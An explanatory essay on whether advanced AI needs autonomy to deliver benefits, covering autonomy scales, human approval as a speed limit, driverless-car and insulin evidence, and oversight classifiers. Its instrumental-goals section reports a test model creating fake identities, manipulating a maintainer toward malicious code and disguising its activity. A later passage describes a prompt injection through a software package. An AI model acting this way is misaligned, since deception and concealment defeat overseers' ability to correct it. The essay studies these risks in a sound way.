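# Whether advanced AI must act autonomously to deliver large benefits to humanity

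## What autonomy and benefit mean in this debate

A route planner such as Google Maps finds the quickest route to an address for a person to drive. A driverless car may plan its route in much the same way, but it also does the driving. People who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have argued for more than a decade about whether it should carry out plans itself or leave that to people. Some hold that AI must act on its own to cure diseases, end material scarcity or make it possible to run a human mind on a computer. Others reply that systems that only inform and advise, or that act under close supervision, could deliver most of these benefits. A few doubt that the grander benefits are possible or desirable.

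The map example comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to the entry on the subject at the discussion forum LessWrong, he used it to argue for "tool AI", which produces information or plans and leaves people to decide whether to use them. An "agent", by contrast, pursues a goal by choosing actions, observing the results and choosing again. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied, according to the same entry, that a tool would be hard to specify and make safe in much the same ways as an agent.

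### Three things called autonomy

In the plainest sense, a system is autonomous to the degree that it chooses and carries out steps without a person approving each one. A driverless car, for example, steers without anyone approving each turn of the wheel. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy in roughly this way, as the extent to which developers design an agent to run without its user's involvement. They point out that a program whose only tool is a calculator can be highly autonomous if it does sums in the background all day with no one watching.

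People also call a system autonomous when it chooses its own subgoals. A self-driving car picks the lanes after a passenger gives it an address. A system told to find a treatment for a disease must decide far more, such as which mechanisms to study and which experiments to run first. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) measures this on a separate scale, "goal complexity". At the lowest level, an agent pursues one goal directly. At higher levels, it breaks a goal into many subgoals and balances them, and at the highest, it generates new goals without a fixed limit and interprets vague instructions. A separate scale makes sense because an agent can plan an entire research programme and still wait for permission at every stage.

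In the remaining sense, which is the alarming one, an autonomous system has goals that people cannot readily change, or runs in a way that they cannot readily stop. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's six-grade autonomy scale reaches this point at its top grade, full autonomy, which they say entails that the principal (the person or group the system acts for) loses control. They think full autonomy is undesirable unless developers have wholly contained the system's effects on the world, tightly limited what it can do, and achieved robust alignment, which means that its goals and behaviour match what its makers and users intend.

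An AI system that is free to choose its own subgoals can choose ones that make it harder to correct. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) discusses "instrumental goals", which nobody programmed but which help a system reach the goal its makers gave it. Its example is a cyber-security test of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that had not yet been released, which the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute disclosed. The model created several fake identities, tried to manipulate a software maintainer into approving malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity so that it looked harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence, which seems right for a single test. Nobody had set the model the subgoal of creating fake identities, but the concealment was worse because people can hardly correct conduct that they cannot see.

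People can also lose the ability to stop a system because of a gap in product design, which is very different from software that works to keep itself running. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 commercial agents and found four that run on their own with no documented stop option.

How much a system can affect is also separate from how autonomously it acts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes them, and a medical AI that suggests diagnoses to a physician with one that administers treatment through connected devices. They grade such differences by combining how much influence a system has with the kind of environment it works in. A system with comprehensive influence that operates only through human intermediaries gets the same grade as one with intermediate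 influence directly over the physical world. The grades are rough, as they acknowledge, but the comparison is a useful reminder that a system that only gives advice can have large effects, good or bad, if everyone follows it.

### Levels of autonomy, and who sets them

Feng and colleagues divide autonomy into five levels according to the role left to the user. To isolate that role, they keep the model, tools, computer and request the same at every level. The request is to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

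| Level | User's role | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it; the agent reads reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent does the work, and consults the user on which literature to explore and whether the references are reliable |
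| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password, a key for an analysis tool or a sign-off on the report's format |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report with code and figures; the user can read its activity log and has only an emergency off-switch |

Only the user's role changes from row to row, so the example illustrates the paper's main point that autonomy is partly a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. Existing products support this point. Staufer and colleagues report that nearly all of the 30 products they studied rely on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), yet span the whole autonomy scale. A single chat product may sit at L1 in ordinary conversation and between L3 and L5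 in its "deep research" mode. ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before it completes a purchase, whereas Perplexity's Comet browser, at L4 to L5, carries on once the user has given an instruction.

Autonomy is only partly independent of capability, though. A developer can set a weak agent to L5, but it will fail unattended. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an older scale, by Morris and colleagues, on which autonomy rises with the generality of the system. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) takes a middle position, in which an agent's capability informs but does not determine how much autonomy an organisation allows it. Some evidence suggests that autonomy does not simply follow capability. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models.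 In the longest sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was smooth across releases of new models, so Anthropic inferred that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercised. The company has an interest in that reading because it sells the agent, but if capability alone set the pace, one would expect a jump at each release.

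Different meanings of autonomy also explain some apparent factual disagreements. *Defining AI Agents* repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Staufer and colleagues place several products at L5. These statements conflict only if "fully autonomous" means the same thing in both. For example, a browser agent may give its user no way to intervene during a task but still do nothing until someone assigns it a task.

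In late 2026, AI agents work alone better when success can be checked automatically. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes 1,000 Anthropic agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. No researcher steered them, although people had chosen the theorem and supplied 60 statements to prove. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a worse result on a task without automatic checking: when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful.

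An earlier vocabulary, still common in discussions of the far future, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which considers what form AI far more capable than people across nearly all mental tasks might take. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on an "open-ended mandate", without waiting for commands, and its aims may be broad and reach far into the future. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom holds that the types do not differ in what they can ultimately achieve, because each could more or less emulate the others. They differ as approaches to the problem of control, so the names are misleading if read as a ranking by power. For example, if people keep asking an oracle what to do next and carry out every answer,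 the result is close to a sovereign that acts through people. Anyone who accepts this accepts that an oracle could in principle deliver any benefit a sovereign could. To argue that autonomy is still needed, they have to show that relying on people to act would be too slow, too expensive or too unreliable.

### Five kinds of benefit

"Benefit" is as loose a word as "autonomy", and the promised goods depend on autonomy in quite different ways.

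The first kind of benefit is knowledge, such as proofs, explanations, designs and candidate drugs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists two solved problems in black hole physics and three working electronic devices that the model designed from scratch. In such cases the system produces information, and a person can still decide whether to act on it, however freely the system worked while producing it.

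In routine services, acting without approval at each step is close to being the benefit itself. The agents in Staufer and colleagues' index fill in forms, place orders, make bookings and run business workflows, and much of their value is that the customer doesn't have to pay attention. A taxi ride would likewise be worse if the passenger had to approve every turn. But these services don't require superhuman ability, and customers don't benefit from a booking agent that is hard to switch off.

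Economic abundance means a vast increase in output. In its extreme form, "post-scarcity", most goods and services cost so little that people need not work for them. Reaching it requires production to take less human attention, and supervising AI takes attention. Protection from catastrophe means defence against engineered pandemics, cyberattacks or somebody else's dangerous AI. A slow response to such threats may be useless. Some people also argue for an AI protector whose mandate could not easily be revoked, which would give it far more power than permission to act quickly.

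The last category is radical changes to human life, such as greatly extended lifespans or whole-brain emulation (mind uploading). Whole-brain emulation means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain. These changes involve research, engineering and a decision about what people want to become. An AI could do all of the research and much of the engineering without having any say in the decision.

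### The argument and its premises

People who see autonomous AI as the route to great benefits usually describe a vision of the future, but their case can be stated as an argument with four premises.

1. Some great goods require capability beyond what people can muster with ordinary tools.
2. Either an AI cannot acquire that capability without autonomy, or people cannot put the capability to use without granting autonomy.
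3. The goods are feasible: nature and economics permit them.
4. The goods are worth the risks that autonomy brings.

The conclusion is that people should build autonomous AI to get these benefits. Any one of the premises can be false even if the others are true. Advocates of tool AI deny the second premise, and people who think mind uploading is impossible deny the third for that benefit alone. Someone might accept the first three premises and still oppose building autonomous AI.

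The second premise combines two claims. The first is that a system must act autonomously to become capable, which would be true if, for instance, it could learn science only by running its own experiments. The second is that it must act autonomously to be useful once it is capable. The first could be true without the second, since a system might need to act freely inside a laboratory simulation during training and then do all of its useful work as an adviser.

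The meaning of "autonomy" can also shift partway through the argument. Suppose a laboratory robot has to run thousands of experiments a night without human approval for each one. This supports the second premise if autonomy means acting without step-by-step approval, but it doesn't support building a system that nobody can redirect. The risks in the fourth premise are very different for these two systems. That premise also depends on an unstated comparison with a closely supervised system. If such a system could deliver the same cure three years later than an autonomous one, the benefit to weigh against the added risk is three years of earlier treatment, which may be enormous but is smaller than the full value of the cure.

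That example shows why "autonomy is necessary" and "autonomy is faster or cheaper" are separate claims. The first means that no less autonomous arrangement would work. A single success under close supervision refutes it for the benefit in question, while successes by autonomous systems cannot establish it, however many there are. Evidence for it would have to show that results get worse as people become more involved. Feng and colleagues say this could happen when the material is so complex that a user who cannot follow it introduces errors the agent would have avoided.

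Claims about speed or cost need matched comparisons, which are hard to find. Anthropic's first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in September 2026, took one researcher and dozens of agents 11 days. The later run without a researcher took 28.7 hours and a third of the output tokens (the units of text a model produces). But it also had a newer model, far more agents and 47 proved lemmas from the first attempt, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from removing the researcher. The effect of human oversight also depends on how often people check the work. *Superintelligence 15* notes that a daily check-in might slow an AI very little, whereas a person who had to understand every decision about how it allots its internal resources would slow it badly. When a benefit has a deadline, as with stopping an attack in progress, enough delay would prevent the benefit altogether,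 and autonomy would then be necessary to deliver it.

"Autonomy will happen anyway" is a prediction about what companies, governments and customers will do, so the relevant evidence is about incentives and adoption. *Superintelligence 15* suggests that overseen systems may lose to autonomous rivals even if the burden of oversight is small compared with the catastrophe it would prevent. Companies are building toward autonomy. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), for example, is a guide to making agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act. The pace is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares popular extrapolations of the length of task that AI can complete with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Even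 a firm forecast of widespread autonomy would not change the case for the second premise, because firms may drop an approval step to save money on a task that people could have supervised well.

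## Human approval as a limit on speed

Firms that drop an approval step often do so because people are slow. A trading program can decide to buy a share in a tiny fraction of a second, and a person who has to approve the purchase needs far longer just to read the request. The essayist Gwern Branwen makes this the economic half of the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. As AI improves, a person who must approve each step becomes the slowest part of the process, so users and companies will prefer agents to tools. (Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, which is a separate claim.)

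### Amdahl's law

Gwern's argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a whole process gains when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is how many times faster that part has become. The remainder, 1 − p, takes as long as before. Suppose an AI's work and a person's review each take half the time, so that p = 0.5. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the whole process becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times faster. If the AI's work becomes instant, p/s falls to zero and the speed-up reaches its maximum of 1/0.5 = 2.

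Gwern uses high-frequency trading as an example of how human approval limits speed. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, the program can never become more than twice as fast, which would be ruinous against rivals without an overseer. Gwern acknowledges that when a program this fast goes wrong, people may struggle to find the problem before the losses mount.

The law also explains why human approval limits speed more as AI gets faster. Suppose a task always needs ten minutes of human review. If the AI's part takes 90 minutes, dropping the review makes the whole task about 11% faster. If the AI's part takes ten minutes, dropping the review doubles the speed, and if it takes one minute, the task becomes eleven times as fast.

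Any slow step can limit how quickly a benefit arrives, whether or not a person causes the delay. If a drug trial has to follow patients for years, removing human approvals from the laboratory work will barely bring the cure forward.

### Reviewing milestones instead of steps

In the trading example, someone reviews every decision, but many jobs don't require that. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps and an AI takes one minute on each. A person could spend ten minutes reviewing each step, hold 20 one-hour reviews at milestones, or let the AI work without review.

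| Arrangement | AI's work (minutes) | Human review (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Total if the AI were ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute review of every step | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 10,100 |
| Twenty one-hour milestone reviews | 1,000 | 1,200 | 2,200 | 1,300 |
| No review | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |

The job takes 11 times as long with step-by-step approval as with no review, and 2.2 times as long with milestone reviews. Switching from step-by-step approval to milestone reviews saves 8,800 of the 10,000 minutes that removing review entirely would save. It also cuts the reviewer's work from about 167 hours to 20. So even if an autonomous system is far faster than one that needs constant approval, a system with occasional review may keep most of the gain in speed.

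In the last column, where the AI is ten times faster, the milestone arrangement takes 13 times as long as the unsupervised one because the reviews still take 1,200 minutes. People could space the reviews further apart, but each would then cover more work. Milestone reviewers already have only 1.2 minutes per step in the original example, compared with ten under full approval.

Sparse review can also take longer than full approval if the AI makes enough mistakes. Suppose a reviewer checks the work every 50 steps, each step has a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the whole block, and the reviewer always catches the mistake and sends the block back. About 60% of blocks have no mistakes (0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times), and the job takes about 3,600 minutes on average, a third of the time under full approval. At a 5% error rate, only about 8% of blocks have no mistakes, and the average rises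 to about 28,600 minutes. Full approval would take about 11,600 minutes because each mistake means redoing only one step. The two methods take equally long at an error rate of a little over 3%. How much supervision slows a job therefore depends partly on how reliable the AI is.

Reviewing an agent's work at milestones doesn't protect against irreversible steps. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database at step 12, a review at step 50 comes too late. The agent can instead ask permission before irreversible steps only. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a job of 1,000 steps would contain eight irreversible ones, and reviewing each for ten minutes would add 80 minutes to the time spent on milestone reviews. The estimate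 comes from Claude's classification of about a million actions, nearly half of them in software engineering, where people can often undo a change. A surgical robot would presumably have a much higher rate. The scheme also depends on recognising an irreversible step before the agent takes it.

Waiting for a reviewer may take longer than the review. Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, describes a study of Anthropic's workforce that the company published in October. Interactive Claude sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person to answer. By Amdahl's law, eliminating those waits would make a session up to five times faster. But Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, points out that this measure counts a person going home for the night as a bottleneck.

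A company can keep working while one agent session sits idle. According to Fortin, the agents that Anthropic's employees started and steered worked six hours for every hour that the employees did, which is possible only if agents run in parallel or after hours. Amdahl's law describes how long one job takes, but a firm with many jobs can have people review one while agents work on the others, until people have no time to review more. Anthropic seems to be close to that point, since even its non-technical staff would need more than half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

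### When nobody could approve each action

Milestone reviews don't help when the benefit comes from continuous action. A self-driving car at 30 miles an hour travels 44 feet every second, so a passenger who had to approve each swerve would usually approve it too late.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury (0.67 against 3.77 per million miles). Waymo based the human rates on police crash records and mileage in the areas where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. It raised the human rate for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are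 never reported to the police. It did not adjust the rate for serious-injury crashes, so that rate is probably too low.

This is an observational comparison by a company with an interest in the result, and the figure for serious injuries is based on about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles, and the reduction was only 48% for rear-end collisions. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. The difference is still too large for small errors in the benchmark to explain, but it might not hold on a rural road in winter.

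Waymo's figures are less informative about the value of autonomy itself. The company compares its cars with ordinary human driving, but the realistic alternative might be a person driving with automatic braking and lane warnings. Some of the benefit may come from sensors and software that could also help a human driver.

Automated insulin delivery has been tested in randomised trials. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to take it as a drug. In an automated system, a sensor measures glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose and a pump delivers it. One such algorithm updates the dose every eight to 12 minutes, according to the diabetes news service Close Concerns (*mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature*). That is 120 to 180 decisions a day, many of them made while the patient is asleep.

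Most automated insulin systems are "hybrid": they adjust the background supply of insulin themselves but rely on the user to report meals. The usual measure of results is "time in range", the share of the day when glucose stays within target limits. *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems* (Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier pooled analysis of randomised trials in type 1 diabetes, in which hybrid systems raised time in range by 10.9 percentage points over other insulin treatments, or about 2.6 hours a day. In type 2 diabetes, *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pools ten randomised trials with 786 adults and reports a gain of 22 points over conventional delivery, or more than five hours a day.

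*Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes in Pregnancy* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 91 pregnant women to automated insulin delivery or standard care, both with continuous glucose monitoring. Women in the automated group spent 65.4% of the time in the stricter blood sugar range used for pregnancy, compared with 50.3% in the standard group. After adjustment, the difference was 12.5 percentage points. Serious complications were too rare to compare. The automated group had one episode of severe low blood sugar and two of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and the standard group had one of ketoacidosis.

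These trials compare automated dosing with treatments that leave more of the dosing to people. *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) is a rare matched comparison of two degrees of autonomy in the same system. All 73 adults used the system with meal announcements for 12 weeks. For the next 12 weeks, 36 stopped announcing meals and 37 continued. The group that stopped finished with glucose in range 66% of the time, against 69% for the group that continued. After adjustment, the group that stopped was 2.2 percentage points worse, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 1.7 points better.

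Removing the user's main remaining task, announcing meals, therefore brought no measurable gain in glucose control, and the trial can't rule out a modest loss. It did spare people the effort of counting carbohydrates at every meal, which is a real benefit. Announcing a meal also differs from approving the system's actions, because it tells the system about the meal before the sensor can detect its effects, and that information may be more useful than permission.

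Driverless cars and insulin pumps can still be under human control. A passenger chooses the destination, and a patient can take off the pump.

### What a human reviewer adds

Human review of an AI's work may be worth the delay if it improves the result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to what an approver does.

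Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever partner did better alone. The combinations beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

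For example, in one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it.

Gwern describes a similar decline in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves the program suggested. By around 2007, players increasingly won by exploiting a human mistake, sometimes just a misclick.

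The 2024 results mostly concern older kinds of AI, but studies of newer systems have not reversed them. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers had AI agents find and pool 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53 and trailed the better partner by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as an idea to test, since studies with divided labour may differ in other ways.

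These averages may understate what people can contribute, because many of the experiments gave them little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave participants a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. When people received both feedback and an explanation from the AI, teams tended to outperform the better partner by 0.30, although the margin of error includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, teams fell 0.31 short. None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so feedback may not have caused the difference. Even if it did, it may not help many approvers, because they may never learn that a command they approved caused harm.

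Whether people can discuss an AI's advice with it may also matter. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with an AI model. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than both. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. In a second set of experiments, people received AI advice with explanations but could not discuss it, and they did worse than unaided people on every question that the AI got wrong.

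The models in the first set are far behind today's, so the gain may differ in size with current models. The contrast still matters for supervision because a request to approve or reject a command is much more like one-way advice than a conversation. A person who questions an agent about its plan may contribute much more than one who repeatedly approves its commands.

### Rubber stamps

A company may want human approval to stop rare disasters as well as to get ordinary questions right. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's programming agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission request. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had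 already answered 50 or more requests.

In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not show that people are careless. But users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to a plan than to single commands. Milestone reviews may therefore improve the quality of oversight as well as its speed.

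Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way developers build and deploy agents weakens human oversight. Products urge users to check for mistakes but give them almost no means of doing so, and long use of automation erodes the skills that checking requires. As Neely recalls, Lisanne Bainbridge had already observed in 1983 that better automation leaves operators with less practice for the moments when they are needed.

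Experienced users seem to supervise AI differently from new users. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, most commonly to supply missing technical context or a correction. Anthropic concludes that they have moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors the users missed.

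People were also less involved in harder work. They had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Claude Code partly made up for this by stopping more often on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Such stops use human attention sparingly if the agent can tell when it needs help, but Anthropic concedes that Claude Code may be stopping at the wrong moments.

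### Automating the check

If human approval is slow and often careless, software can do some of the checking. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a separate classifier checks each action before it takes effect. It blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems, and the agent then tries another approach or prompts the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the product returns to manual approval.

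This classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. Adding human approval to the classifier would therefore have raised the number caught from 937 to 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, an increase of about half a percentage point.

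Anthropic sells the product, and its testers were not risking their own work, which may have made them careless. Its data on real use show a similar pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

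Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Yet business customers who use auto mode submit only about 25% more finished code changes, a smaller gain than Amdahl's law might suggest, and some of that difference may come from more productive people choosing it. One likely reason the gain is small is that other human steps now limit output. People still have to decide what to build, and at companies such as Adobe, engineers still review the finished changes.

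Automated checks also have weaknesses. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that they are better than constant requests for approval, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Willison also describes an attack in which a software package instructs the agent to run a second, malicious package before testing its code, and doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent it. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which adds no delay at each step. A classifier can only estimate whether a command is dangerous, whereas software that checks mathematical proofs verifies every step exactly.

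A firm can combine these methods. Neely recommends fewer requests for approval, a second check by a different system, and a short list of actions that always need a person's permission. Anthropic gives similar advice about its own product but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. Reviewers who see only high-stakes requests would add little delay, and they would not have to click through dozens of routine ones first.

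## Whether a system must act in order to become highly capable

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents should become more intelligent than tools, which cannot act, because an AI that is good at choosing actions can also choose which examples to study, how long to work on a problem and what to change in its own design. If that is right, an AI adviser might never become good enough to find the cures people want from it. Fewer and better-placed reviews can make a supervised system nearly as fast as an autonomous one, but they would be little help if a system that cannot act also learns less.

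### Five places where a system can act

In an essay, Gwern counts almost any choice a program makes as an action if the program could learn to choose better. Gwern sorts these choices by when they occur in the development and use of a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training adjusts.

| Where the choice occurs | Example | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
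| Inside a computation | Focusing on part of an input, or computing for longer on a hard problem | A single answer |
| In training | Picking the next batch of examples, or how far to adjust the network | How fast the network learns |
| In selecting data | Asking for the most informative new example | What the network learns from |
| In design | Searching for a better arrangement of the network's layers | The next network |
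| In the outside world | Moving a robot arm, or running an experiment and adapting it | The world, and the data that come back |

Choices inside a computation clearly make systems better. Gwern's main example is attention, a mechanism that gives more weight to the relevant parts of an input. Networks with attention translate text and classify images better than networks without it. But today's leading language models all use attention, including chatbots that only answer questions, and nobody proposes that a person should approve which parts of the input it emphasizes. *RLP* (2025) describes a newer example, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it predicts the next piece of text and receives a reward if the reasoning improved the prediction. This is reinforcement learning, which means training a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions, but the model's actions affect only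 its own written reasoning.

Gwern argues that no hard boundary separates a program from its environment, only layers, and that a program can do more when it controls more of them. That may be true as engineering, but the dispute about autonomy concerns the outer layers, where an action changes something people care about. Karnofsky's tool AI could make all the inner choices, just as Google Maps compares many routes before it displays one. Attention is one of these inner choices, so evidence that it improves translation is not evidence against tool AI.

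Gwern's better examples come from the last row of the table. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that the human records did not contain. A robot arm is a harder case because a collection of random arm movements would include almost no successful grips, so a system could hardly learn to grip just by studying the collection. The system has to try a movement, keep what worked and try something close to it.

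These examples show that a system can learn things by practice that it cannot learn from records. However, AlphaGo practised on a simulated board, where it could make every move without approval and without affecting anything outside the computer. Medicine and economics have no simulator as accurate as a simulated Go board, so an AI that had to learn them by practice would need to do some of that practice in the real world.

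### Choosing what to learn from

The mathematics behind Gwern's claim is clearest in active learning, in which a system chooses which examples someone labels. Suppose an adhesive holds below some temperature between 0 and 100°C and fails above it, and an engineer wants to find the threshold to within one degree. If the test temperatures are random, the engineer needs roughly 100 tests before neighbouring tests are about a degree apart. A learner that chooses its tests starts at 50°C. If the adhesive fails, the next test is at 25°C, and if it holds, at 75°C. Each test halves the range, so seven tests narrow it from 100 degrees to about 0.8.

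In general, reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε labels if the examples are random, but only about log₂(1/ε) if the learner chooses them. The computer scientist Sanjoy Dasgupta points out in *Two faces of active learning* that this would reduce a million labels to about 20.

How many tests active learning saves depends heavily on the problem. Suppose the adhesive fails only inside an unknown band one degree wide. It will almost certainly hold in a test at 50°C, which rules out hardly anything, and the learner may need about 100 tests to find the band. Noise also reduces the advantage. According to the bounds Dasgupta surveys, if even the best possible rule gets 10% of cases wrong, active learning at high accuracy cuts the number of labels only about tenfold.

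Choosing its own examples can make a learner worse. Dasgupta describes data in four groups along a line, with 90% of the points in the two outermost groups. A simple learner gets labels for a few random points, guesses a threshold, and then requests labels only for points near it. Since the first few points probably come from the outer groups, the learner can miss an inner group and remain confident about it. It then settles on a rule with 5% error when 2.5% is possible, however many more labels it requests. Better methods avoid this by continuing to consider every rule that fits the labels so far.

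Active learning also needs less autonomy than Gwern's use of it might suggest. The learner chooses a question, and a person can run the test and report the answer. Approving seven tests is less work than approving 100. But each question depends on the previous answer, so the tests can't run at the same time. If a test takes a week, seven chosen tests take seven weeks, while a laboratory with enough equipment could run 100 random ones in one week. A slow reviewer would add a delay to every round. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) goes further and proposes a way to turn an AI's predictions into experimental designs without reinforcement learning agents.

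### Whether an agent can ever be worse than a tool

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can always decline to do anything except communicate, in which case it is a tool. So where actions don't help, it does as well as a tool, and where they do help, it does better. In symbols, let T be the set of strategies open to a tool, A the larger set open to an agent, and V(π) the score that strategy π earns on a task. Since A contains everything in T,

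max V(π) over A ≥ max V(π) over T.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible strategies, and training may find a much worse one. Gwern acknowledges this by adding two conditions: the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and its horizon must be long enough for exploration to be worthwhile. In Dasgupta's example, the simple active learner could have picked its points at random, so its options included everything a passive learner could do. It still ended up with twice the achievable error, even with unlimited data, because its method never sampled from the right region.

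Gwern also accepts that the proof is consistent with tools and agents being equally intelligent, and concedes that the agent's approach is harder to implement, may need far more computation in training, and can use data less efficiently. Gwern claims that agents will eventually outperform tools as computers and datasets grow.

More importantly, V measures only success at the task, leaving out accidents, the cost of supervision and whether anyone trusts the system. The proof also assumes that both systems face the same circumstances, but people treat a system differently when it can act. A hospital might give complete patient records to an AI that cannot send them anywhere and refuse them to one that can, in which case the system with fewer options would have better data.

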